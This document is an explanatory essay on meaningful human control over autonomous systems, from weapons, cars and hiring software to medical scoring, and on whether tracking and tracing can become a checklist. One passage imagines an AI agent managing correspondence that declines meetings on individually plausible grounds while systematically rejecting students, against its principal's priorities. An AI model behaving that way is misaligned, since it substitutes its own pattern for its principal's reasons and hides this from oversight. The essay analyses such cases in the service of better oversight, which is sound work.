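# Can Meaningful Human Control Be Reduced to a Checklist?

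## What meaningful human control is and how it became a list of properties

Meaningful human control (MHC) is the kind of control over an autonomous system that makes it right to hold people responsible for what the system does. Autonomous systems are machines or programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step, such as a weapon that selects its own targets or a car that steers itself through traffic. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2018, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands proposed a theory of MHC with two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing. In 2021, a larger group at the same university used those conditions to derive four properties for developers to build into their systems. By then, researchers had also applied the idea to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and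 the moderation of social media.

### The responsibility gap

With a simple tool, responsibility is usually easy to place. Someone who injures another person with a hammer is to blame, and the hammer's maker is not, unless a defect caused the injury. Responsibility can be harder to place when a system acts on its own. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the problem in 2004, writing about machines that learn.

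*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) begins with two cases. In one, which is imagined, a crew programs and activates an armed drone that then chooses its targets and kills civilians by mistake. In the other, which happened in 2016, a driver died with his car in autonomous mode because its software mistook a large white truck ahead for part of the sky. In cases like these, everyone involved may have an excuse. The crew did not pick the target, the programmers did not send the drone on that mission, and the driver had trusted a system whose workings he could not see.

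Older technologies cause accidents too, and societies have found acceptable ways to share responsibility for them in aviation and medicine. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), the paper with the four properties, gives several reasons why those solutions do not carry over easily to AI. Systems that learn change their behaviour, so nobody can predict it precisely over time. Even the programmers may be unable to explain a given decision. Such systems also affect many people, including some who never chose to deal with them, such as a pedestrian who encounters an automated car. Where there is little supervision, people may discover the harm only afterwards.

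Declaring somebody responsible in advance does not solve the problem. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that blaming a person who lacked them may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The person has to have the right kind of control beforehand. This control is called MHC, and it has always been difficult to say what it consists of.

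### Article 36 and the weapons debate

An early source of the phrase "meaningful human control" is *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The government had promised in parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But under a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 replied that "human control" was too vague to exclude this, since a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

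Article 36 also defined this with a list of requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that the list was not necessarily complete.

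So the concept came with a short list of requirements almost from the start. But in the same paper, Article 36 objected to treating the law of war as a matter for software testing. A commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody can say in advance how much harm would be excessive. Article 36 held that this takes a moral judgement by someone who is free to judge otherwise. The wish for definite requirements and the suspicion that judgement cannot be written down as requirements have both persisted in discussions of the concept.

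A few months later the organisation took its case to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) contains the example that later writers repeat most often, of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is "in the loop", as engineers put it, but has no meaningful control.

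The memo also examines an existing type of weapon, sensor-fused munitions, which search a set area for objects that match a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area shortly before launch and cannot intervene afterwards. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. On Article 36's analysis, whether the commander still controls the attack depends on how narrow the target profile is, how large the search area is and how long the weapon operates alone. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there and to apply the law to it. These factors are all matters of degree, and the memo does not specify how small an area or how short a time is enough. Article 36 asks states to explain how they decide this for weapons they already own.

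Article 36 (2014) then urged states to make MHC an explicit legal requirement. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that as the phrase spread, people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Article 36 (2016) described MHC as a way to structure a productive debate and said it had never offered the phrase as the debate's conclusion.

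The debate is still open. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), the CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, partly by removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are the properties engineers would have had the best chance of testing. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that in November the member states agreed to work on rules for two more years and left open whether those rules would be binding.

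### Guidance control

By 2018 the principle had wide support among scholars and policy-makers, but neither regulators nor designers had a detailed theory of what it required of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for one in the debate about free will.

Some philosophers in that debate believe that people are responsible for their actions only if their choices escape ordinary causes. On that view, it is hard to see how a person could still be responsible when a machine makes the decision. Compatibilists believe that a person can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes, as long as the person has the right capacity for rational control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not take sides on free will in general, but they build on a compatibilist theory because it allows a person to act through a machine and still be responsible for the result.

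The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998. They argue that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which they test by examining the process in her that leads to the action, called the mechanism. The mechanism must respond to reasons, meaning that it can recognise strong reasons to act and produce the action across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue may fully accept that he ought to go out and help, but be unable to do it. He is excused because his mechanism does not respond to reasons he himself accepts.

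The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza argue that she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of those effects, and she must have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, since she knew what she was relying on. By contrast, a brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons perfectly well, but those reasons are another person's.

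Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it with an idea from the philosophy of mind, that human thinking and deciding can take place partly outside the head. If that is right, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza's two questions then apply to people and machines together: does the whole arrangement respond to reasons, and has somebody taken responsibility for it?

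### Tracking and tracing

Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief is knowledge only if it follows the facts, so that the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. The mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room in this way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the mercury does not move if the humidity changes and the temperature does not, because it tracks only temperature. Likewise, a person who always takes a new job when the salary is higher, and only for that reason, is tracking money and not necessarily the rewards of the work.

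What a system tracks is therefore a question about what it would do if things were different. Suppose that a soldier relies on a system to tell her whether children are present at a target. For the system to track this fact, two statements must hold:

- if children were present, the system would indicate that they were;
- if no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

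MHC also requires that the system's behaviour would change to match if the moral reasons of the people using it changed, whether because they learned something or because the situation was different.

A well-known failure in image recognition shows why good results are not enough. Researchers trained a program that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but it did so using the background of the photographs. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so the program would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

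According to the 2018 paper, a decision-making system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The two adverbs make proof part of the condition, which matters for what came later. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave them out when they restate the condition.

The reasons must be human, but they need not be the operator's. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that a public authority has set, and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, however its driver prefers to interpret them. How responsive a system must be also depends on the setting. A care robot, for example, should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should. Whose reasons count and how much response is enough are moral questions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the definition may still disagree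 about a particular case.

They also accept that a system can be under MHC and do wrong. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is plainly culpable.

Tracing is the condition that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person with proper technical and moral understanding of it. Drunk driving is a familiar example. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

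With autonomous systems, the chain of responsibility runs through several people and machines. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that steer them apart in emergencies. In that split second, pilots defer to these systems by default, though they may override them. Pilots are supposed to make sure beforehand that the equipment will let them do what they ought to do. But they cannot take an aircraft apart, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to any of these people who failed at their task. Designers owe it to users to make such checks possible.

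Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody intends harm. A weapon's programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, which they see as the commanders' job. The commanders know that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. No single person has both kinds of understanding, which creates a responsibility gap.

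The two philosophers meant their conditions as design requirements, and they understood design broadly. If an automated car copes badly with cyclists, a town can keep it under MHC by giving it a separate lane. A licensing authority can help meet the tracing condition by training drivers in what the car will and will not do. But the two did not say which features a developer should build in, or how to tell whether a system had them.

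### From two conditions to four properties

Operationalization means turning an abstract concept into something people can design for, observe or measure. A school operationalizes literacy when it sets a reading test. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to do something similar for the tracking and tracing conditions, which left practical questions unanswered, such as who the relevant human is in a given situation, whether the machine itself must recognise moral reasons, and whether and how somebody must check that the people around the system understand it.

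The thirteen authors came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They worked by abduction, which is reasoning from a result back to something that could produce it, using a scheme by the design theorist Kees Dorst. In the kind of problem they faced, the designer knows what value she wants to achieve and what principle would bring it about, but not yet what to make. Here the value was MHC, and the principle was tracking and tracing. The group brainstormed solutions that might meet both the tracking and tracing conditions, sorted the ideas into themes and condensed the themes into four properties.

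They did not test the four properties empirically, either by building a system that has them or by comparing systems with and without them. The case for the properties rests on the argument connecting each one to the theory and on the group's breadth of expertise. Another group starting from the same two conditions could have arrived at a different list.

The authors illustrate the properties with two scenarios. The first concerns a conditionally automated car. It keeps its lane, adjusts its speed, responds to other vehicles and pedestrians, and can normally complete a whole trip without help. The manufacturer stresses this in its advertising. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car alerts her with a message on a display and a loud sound. The car does not monitor whether she is paying attention. It recognizes objects and predicts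 what others will do using machine learning on data from tests on public roads.

The other scenario is AI-based hiring. Applicants record video answers to questions the employer set in advance. Software then scores them by linking their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. The training data are interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the software lists the applicants who advance to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receives an explanation of them. The employer likes the system because it replaces costly screening staff, and hopes it will discriminate less than people do.

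#### A moral operational design domain

Car makers use the term operational design domain for the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as types of road and weather. Outside that domain, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to a moral operational design domain (moral ODD), an explicit statement of the situations in which a system can operate and morally ought to. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon but ought not to be.

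For the car, the moral reasons in the statement might include safety, shorter journeys and the independence of older people. For the hiring system, the employer's reasons might include less discrimination and a larger pool of applicants, while the applicants may care about how they can present themselves. Developers should find these reasons through literature reviews, interviews and workshops with the people concerned. They must then keep the system within the domain. For example, they can use geofencing, which confines a vehicle to a mapped area, or a protection like the one in aircraft that blocks commands beyond safe limits.

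The property supports both conditions, tracing and tracking. A clear statement helps tracing because it makes people aware of what the system's actions mean morally. If the system stays within that statement, it also responds better to human reasons, which helps tracking. The authors admit that moral boundaries stay blurred and that assessing whether a system keeps to them is "not a binary check".

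#### Compatible representations

People and machines that work together need some picture of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. The property requires that these pictures, called representations, be appropriate and fit together. If the driver believes the car is in control while its software represents her as being in control, nobody is driving. The designers also have to decide how much the car should represent about a pedestrian. Position and direction may be enough, or the car may also need to represent age and intentions.

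In hiring, competence is the difficult thing to represent. An employer and an applicant can understand teamwork or creativity differently, and the correlations that the software has learned can match neither understanding. This property supports tracking, since a system can hardly respond to reasons that it represents wrongly or not at all.

#### Ability and authority

People who bear responsibility must be able to act on it, and must not merely be there to take the blame. The authors borrow a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his colleagues, which one can write as an ordering:

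ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person's authority over a task should not exceed their ability to perform it, and their responsibility should not exceed their authority. (One later sentence in the paper reverses ability and authority, apparently by mistake.) Ability includes skill, tools and time. A driver whose car warns her only at the last second has full authority but almost no ability. The same is true of a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but simply approves what the software recommends.

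The paper does not tie this property by name to either condition. The property seems to bear on both, because a person who can bring the system back into its moral ODD helps it respond to reasons and is a better end point for tracing than a person who cannot. Of the properties, it is also the closest to Article 36's original complaint about the fire button.

#### Explicit links between actions and people

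The last property, which serves tracing, requires links between what the AI does and the decisions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. Looking forward, anyone who makes a decision with moral implications, whether in designing or using the system, should know at that moment that they bear responsibility for it, even if a machine will carry it out. Looking backward, it should be easy to identify the human decisions that led to any consequence of the system's actions. The paper therefore calls for all relevant human decisions to be logged and reported. It acknowledges that this may demand more than the 2018 account did, but defends the requirement because it makes tracing open to inspection.

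In the car scenario, a forward link might be a reminder to the driver of her duty to help possible victims, given after the car detects an accident and pulls over. In hiring, it might be an explanation of each score in terms of what the job requires. Backward links are hardest to establish where many people and devices have contributed to one outcome, and the proposal for those cases is to change organisations and policy as well as the software.

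### Three claims about the list

A checklist is a fixed set of items, each marked as met or not met, that people use to design, review or approve a system. The four properties, as published, are not a checklist, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree and leave the metrics to whoever applies it in a particular setting. They do not claim that the four together are sufficient for MHC, though they believe that a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under MHC.

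Still, the properties are easy to turn into a checklist. A reviewer can ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a written moral ODD exists, whether the operator has been trained on the system's limits, whether there is a way to override the system, and whether the developers keep a log of decisions.

People disagree about what turning MHC into a list of properties does to it. Some claim that the properties make the ideal usable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, for example, expect them to help practitioners take concrete steps that a philosophical definition alone does not suggest. Others claim that the properties replace the ideal with boxes to tick, so that a company could have the document, the override and the log while nobody is in a position to answer for what its system does. Still others think the result depends mostly on who applies the list, what they know, and whether a "no"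 can stop a system from going into use.

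## Philosophical arguments: what changes when moral conditions become engineering properties

Turning the philosophers' account of MHC into a reviewer's checklist takes two steps. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took the first when they derived four properties from tracking and tracing. The second is to turn those properties into yes-or-no questions. Moral content can be lost at either step, and critics do not always say which one they mean. Some of their arguments, if they succeed, show that no list could keep that content, however carefully it was written. Others show only that people who write and use lists tend to lose it, which leaves room for a better list.

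The dispute does not divide philosophers from engineers. Veluwenkamp, who raised one of the main objections, also co-wrote the thirteen-author paper that proposed the four properties, as did van den Hoven. Santoni de Sio commented on a draft of it. Veluwenkamp intends his objection to help people who want to operationalize MHC.

The hiring scenario is a good test of the arguments because so much in it depends on the word "competence". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the meanings of the skills it covers "highly fluid, context-dependent, and contestable". An interviewer can work with such meanings, but a program has to compute something definite.

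### The reasons that ought to count and the reasons somebody wrote down

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anybody notices it. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida brings an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to bring the umbrella but no normative one. People can also know the facts but misjudge what those facts give them reason to do.

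The 2018 account of tracking left open which kind of reason a system must respond to. Veluwenkamp found that later researchers had mostly settled on something close to motivating reasons. In a 2018 paper on convoys of automated lorries, Calvert and colleagues treated any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as an intention or a plan, as a reason. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons on a scale from near to distant. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves it to get home, and wants to be home early to be rested for work. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful, but it consists of intentions and plans, and the driver can be mistaken at every point on it.

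Veluwenkamp starts from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, on which MHC is based. Someone with a drug addiction has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it. Fischer and Ravizza excuse her because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. Their account must therefore concern normative reasons, and if MHC depends on it for its plausibility, tracking must concern normative reasons too. On this view, a system that simply did whatever its users wanted would not be under MHC. Veluwenkamp concedes that someone could still define MHC by motivating reasons, but says they would need a different justification. He also assumes that normative reasons are facts and do not depend on what a person already wants, a common view that some philosophers reject.

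This matters for the moral ODD because of how developers would fill it in. Besides interviews and workshops, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour, as a way to keep the software's model of people accurate. The technique could at best recover the reasons that moved people, which may differ from the reasons they give in interviews. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that it is enough even for that, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality it assumes.

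In the hiring scenario, an applicant should advance because she would do the job well. But the software learned from managers' ratings of current staff, so its interview scores measure how closely applicants resemble the people those managers rated highly, instead of measuring competence. Compatible representations alone do not fix this, because the employer, the applicants and the software could all share the same mistaken idea of competence, such as one in which steady eye contact shows reliability.

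People's reasons also change. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies MHC to people who create with generative AI, and observes that a system can predict that someone likes blue without responding to her reason for using blue in a particular work. Cao describes a loop in which a system predicts what a user will like from her past preferences, produces similar output and treats her acceptance as more data. If the employer retrained the hiring software on the people it had selected, the software's past selections would shape its measure of competence in the same way.

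Sometimes the relevant reasons do not settle the matter. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. Suppose one applicant is patient with colleagues and another is quick to see what is wrong with a plan. There may be no fact about which of them is more competent. The software will still give one of them 71 points and the other 69, and if the passing score is 70, one will be rejected even though the reasons did not decide between them.

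No method guarantees that the reasons in a document are the right ones, since the people who write it can be mistaken. A personnel manager who writes nothing down and goes by her own idea of competence can be mistaken too. Veluwenkamp's argument only rules out defining tracking as agreement with recorded preferences. A developer can write reasons down and still treat the document as open to correction. Whether developers do so depends on their habits and deadlines, so this loss is likely but avoidable.

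### Reasons that never reach the record

A system can respond only to reasons made available to it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) build an objection on this point in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*. Their example is NarxCare, which clinicians in the United States use when deciding whether to prescribe opioids. It scores each patient's risk of addiction or drug abuse. Its full list of inputs is not public, but they reportedly include whether the patient has a criminal record, has experienced sexual assault or has travelled a long way to a doctor or pharmacy. People in rural areas travel a long way to any doctor. In one study the paper cites, 20 per cent of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around among doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

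Better data would fix some of this, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that it could not fix all of it, because some of what a doctor needs to know about pain can only come from the patient. They describe a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged because of her high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record was later found to include her pet's medication. When the score outweighs the patient's account, she becomes a source of information, like a blood sample, rather than someone who contributes knowledge. On their view, the tracking condition then fails because the reasons of a relevant person never reach the system. Santoni de Sio has warned that people in such conditions easily mistake the dominant reasons for the relevant ones.

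The two draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, the wrongs people suffer as knowers. One of her cases is even harder for anyone who writes specifications. Before postpartum depression was a shared concept, women who had it could not explain it to others. Designers could not have learned that reason from a workshop and put it into a moral ODD, however many women attended.

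Applicants in the hiring scenario are in a similar position to the patients. They supply a video, and the software extracts features from it. One applicant may pause because she is translating from her first language, and another's face may move little because of an illness. Both could offer explanations that bear directly on what the recording shows about their competence, but the scenario gives them no way to do so. Cao extends the point to any system that admits only the preferences a model can recognise, and concludes that taking part in such a system is not enough for MHC.

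Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that claims of epistemic injustice in health AI need demonstrable support, and questions the assumption that such injustice is always incompatible with MHC. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do cite some support, a study in which clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. This suggests that records outweigh patients' accounts in some consultations, but it does not show how often those accounts would have been right. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also limit their claim. In radiology, for example, they see little harm in extracting data from patients who say nothing.

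Only Fricker's case supports the claim that exclusion is inevitable, because nobody can list a reason that nobody can yet express. The other exclusions come from decisions about inputs, and a developer who let applicants comment on their recordings would undo part of the damage if somebody read the comments.

### A capacity and a finite number of tests

Tracking is a capacity in the same sense as solubility. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because solubility concerns what the salt would do. A test records only what a system does in a limited number of circumstances.

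Two hiring programs could give identical scores to every applicant in a test even though one responds to evidence of teamwork and the other to a manner of speaking common among the firm's successful staff. Their scores would differ only for an applicant who cooperates well and speaks differently. A tester who suspects this problem can check for it, for instance by having an actor record the same answers in two accents and comparing the scores. But she can only test for problems she has thought of, and she cannot list every possible one.

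The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, a view known as holism about reasons. If he is right, a tester cannot check reasons one at a time, as would be possible if each always counted the same way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts this view and concludes that nobody could write a complete code of the relevant reasons. For example, an AI assistant may turn down unsolicited requests from the media, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. One could add an exception for collaborators, but some further circumstance could defeat that exception too. The same is true of competence, since long silences might count against an applicant who would answer emergency calls and in favour of one who would counsel the bereaved.

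If Dancy is right, some loss is inevitable, because any finite list leaves out circumstances that would change how the listed reasons count. But philosophers dispute his view, and Baum and colleagues adopt it only as a working assumption. They would give it up if repeated revision across many uses produced a stable statement of the reasons.

Tests of single decisions can also miss a pattern. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week, there is a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. But it disproportionately declines requests from students, which tend to arrive at short notice, and the head considers supervising students an important duty. Hiring software could likewise make each rejection on plausible grounds and still reject almost everyone who changed careers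 late.

Even if holism is false, passing a finite number of tests is not the same as having a capacity. This holds for people too. An examiner who has watched a learner drive for half an hour reasonably concludes that he can drive on roads neither of them has seen. Tests can be evidence that a system responds to reasons, though the strength of that evidence depends on the tests. But a requirement that the system respond to reasons loses content when it becomes a requirement that the system has passed the tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly invited this change by asking for responsiveness that is demonstrable and verifiable. Anyone who believes that nobody can verify such a capacity disagrees with their 2018 theory as well as with the checklist.

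### Understanding and the record of it

Reviewers cannot directly inspect the understanding that tracing requires, so they inspect evidence of it, such as a log of decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for such a log and suggest documenting design choices in value hierarchies, which are diagrams that break a broad moral notion into properties that suit the setting and then into concrete requirements. For the hiring system, such a diagram might lead from fair assessment to scores that applicants can understand, and then to a written explanation after every interview.

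Suppose the log shows that a personnel manager set the passing score on 3 March, after completing a course on the software's limits. The entry establishes who decided, but not whether she knew that the scores derive from old performance ratings or gave any thought to turning people away on that basis. The person named in the log may also have the wrong role. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine, physicians themselves must have meaningful human control, because only they can answer for what happens between clinician, patient and machine. In their view, it is not enough to trace responsibility to somebody who is legally responsible for the system, such as a lawmaker.

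Cao met the same difficulty when devising questions for creators to ask themselves about their use of generative AI, modeled on the questions investors put to founders. One is what kind of output the creator would reject even if it were visually impressive. Cao warns against treating the answers as a test of authorship. An articulate person may explain their choices very well without having controlled anything, while someone with real control may struggle to put it into words. People also invent reasons afterwards. Cao suggests asking whether a reason made any difference to what the person did, and comparing people's accounts with their revisions and rejections.

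If the manager's record followed that advice, it would show whether she had ever moved the passing score or advanced someone the software had rejected, and what she had noticed that made her do it. Such entries are better evidence of understanding than a training certificate, though they too can be invented. No record amounts to understanding, but some are much better evidence of it than others, so how much is lost depends on which records the list requires.

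A log can also help others find out who is responsible for a harm, which the philosophical condition does not do. Veluwenkamp separates this problem from whether anyone is responsible at all, though people often confuse the two. When many people have worked on a system, somebody may be responsible although nobody can say who. But a log cannot make someone responsible if nobody was. If an organisation keeps perfect records of decisions by people who did not understand them, it can identify who made each decision, but it still has a responsibility gap.

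### The whole system and its parts

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe medical AI as part of a larger arrangement that includes the patients who supply the data, the developers, the doctors, the managers who decide whether doctors must use the software, and the rules under which they all work. Tracking is a condition on this whole arrangement. The four properties, as published, also concern the combination of people and AI. But reviewers usually examine separate parts, such as a program, an operator or a log, and every part can be in order while the whole is not.

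Suppose the hiring software stays within its moral ODD, and the manager is properly trained and may overrule it. If she works from its list of applicants who passed, she never sees a competent applicant whom it left out, so she does not know there is a decision to overrule. A reviewer who asks whether she can overrule the software will learn that she can, but not that she never sees the rejected applicants.

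The same thing happens in practice with NarxCare. Formally, it only supports decisions, and the physician decides whether to prescribe. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, citing work by Oliva, report that physicians who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and may even lose their licence. People often rely too much on automated advice, and here the legal risk gives physicians another reason to do so. The measure of success makes this worse, because the system counts as efficient if prescriptions fall, whatever happens to the patients who lost their medication.

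A reviewer checking the property of ability and authority could catch this if she asked what happens to a doctor who disagrees with the score, but not if she asked only whether the doctor can disagree. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues support asking the first, harder question, since they count oversight procedures, administrative discretion and policy among the things that determine people's ability and authority. They also recommend "designing for emergence", which means arranging the social, physical and technical conditions so that good behaviour tends to arise, since nobody can prescribe every interaction.

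A checklist whose items cover only the parts of a system therefore cannot guarantee MHC, however good the items are. But a checklist can also include items about the whole system. For example, a reviewer could follow the cases of twenty rejected applicants from the recording to the rejection letter, asking at every stage who could have stopped the rejection. This takes far longer than checking that an override exists, which is the main reason to expect checklists to leave it out.

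### The caveats and what they protect

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that the properties are matters of degree and may not suffice for MHC, and they say that deciding how much of each is enough requires a thorough, qualitative analysis of the particular setting. They want humans, not the software, to decide when a system should depart from its moral ODD. Those humans may also decide that AI should not be used in a setting at all.

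Meaningful human control may itself be a matter of degree. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a 2026 paper that adapts MHC to scientific research, notes that it is unclear whether the 2018 account makes control all-or-nothing, and treats control as a continuum. If so, a checklist loses information even when the reviewer's judgement is sound, because a system that barely qualifies gets the same tick as one that qualifies easily.

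Two weak points remain after the caveats. First, the claim that the properties are necessary covers only systems that completely lack one of them. It does not support any particular pass mark above zero, so whoever writes the checklist must choose one and defend it. Second, the claim that improving any of the properties to some extent will lead to better tracking or tracing, and so to more MHC, is not true in general. If the moral ODD contains a mistaken idea of competence, holding the software to it more strictly makes the software follow the mistake more closely. If a manager does not understand the score, a more detailed log does not change that. The second claim matters because it encourages organisations to add up small improvements as if each were worth something by itself.

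Baum and colleagues offer a more promising defence of written specifications. They accept that nobody can write the relevant reasons down completely, and ask instead for an "articulated specification" that states the purposes of the task, what the system may and may not do, the considerations that should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand over to a person. The person who delegates the task then inspects what the system did, revises the document and repeats the process. Others must be able to challenge the document, and it must show which parts are provisional.

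Baum and colleagues also hold that writing the reasons down binds the person who writes them. An employer who states what competence means for a job makes a commitment that a rejected applicant can hold the employer to. On this view, operationalization can add moral content. Their account is philosophical and untested as a method, and they admit that a specification is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the system respond to it.

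### The cost of leaving the ideal vague

Those who worry that a checklist would strip meaningful human control (MHC) of its content tend to compare the checklist with the ideal at its best, but people seldom apply the ideal that well. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that even supporters of an MHC requirement are far from agreeing on its content. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report similar complaints from Cummings, who called the concept ill-defined, and Ekelhof, who objected that it ignores the context in which people operate weapons.

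Some of the vagueness in "meaningful human control" is deliberate. Roff and Moyes, in a paper for Article 36, explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs to be defined collectively, and they describe the concept as a space for discussion and negotiation. This openness suits diplomats but does not help a hospital that must soon decide whether to switch a system on.

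A requirement that rules nothing out is easy to meet. The employer in the hiring scenario could sincerely say that humans remain in control because managers decide whom to hire. That claim is compatible with the bare phrase "meaningful human control", but not with the property of ability and authority if the managers merely approve what the software recommends. The property therefore gives a rejected applicant grounds for complaint that she would otherwise lack. Despite their criticism, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio see the same advantage. They pass over a more general account of MHC in medicine, by Braun and colleagues, partly because it gives no concrete guidance on how to tell whether clinicians are in control of a particular system. They prefer tracking and tracing because designers can use them from the start.

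The vagueness objection therefore supports making the ideal specific. It does not support yes-or-no items in particular, since an articulated specification is specific too.

### Which purpose each property serves

Whether an engineering property preserves the content of MHC depends on why people wanted MHC. Cao cites two philosophers, Scott Robbins on the concept's many possible interpretations and Jovana Davidovic on how its requirements depend on its purpose. In hiring, the human in control might be the manager, the developer, the applicant or a legislator. They might control the training data, the score, the final choice, or whether firms may use such software at all. A reviewer who asks whether the manager can overrule the score has already chosen one of these combinations.

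Amoroso and Tamburrini assign three roles to human control over weapons. People should act as a failsafe against malfunctions, someone should be accountable when a weapon causes a breach of the law, and humans should make the decisions about other people's lives, bodies and property. Veluwenkamp, citing Horowitz and Scharre (2015), proposes judging an operationalization of MHC by whether it removes the worries that led people to ask for MHC. The four properties meet that standard unevenly. Ability and authority help people act as a failsafe, and so do compatible representations, because a manager cannot correct an error she cannot recognise. Explicit links support accountability.

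Tracking may not serve accountability at all. Classical utilitarians believe that everyone always has the same moral reason, which is to bring about the most happiness. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, none belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so we could know that a system tracks the right reasons without knowing who should answer for the harm it does.

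Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of MHC. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many versions of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. They can settle for motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they can let tracing alone determine who is responsible and use tracking only to require that the system respond to the right reasons and facts. He considers this last option the most plausible. If he is right, even a thorough review of the hiring system's moral ODD does not show who is responsible for a wrongful rejection.

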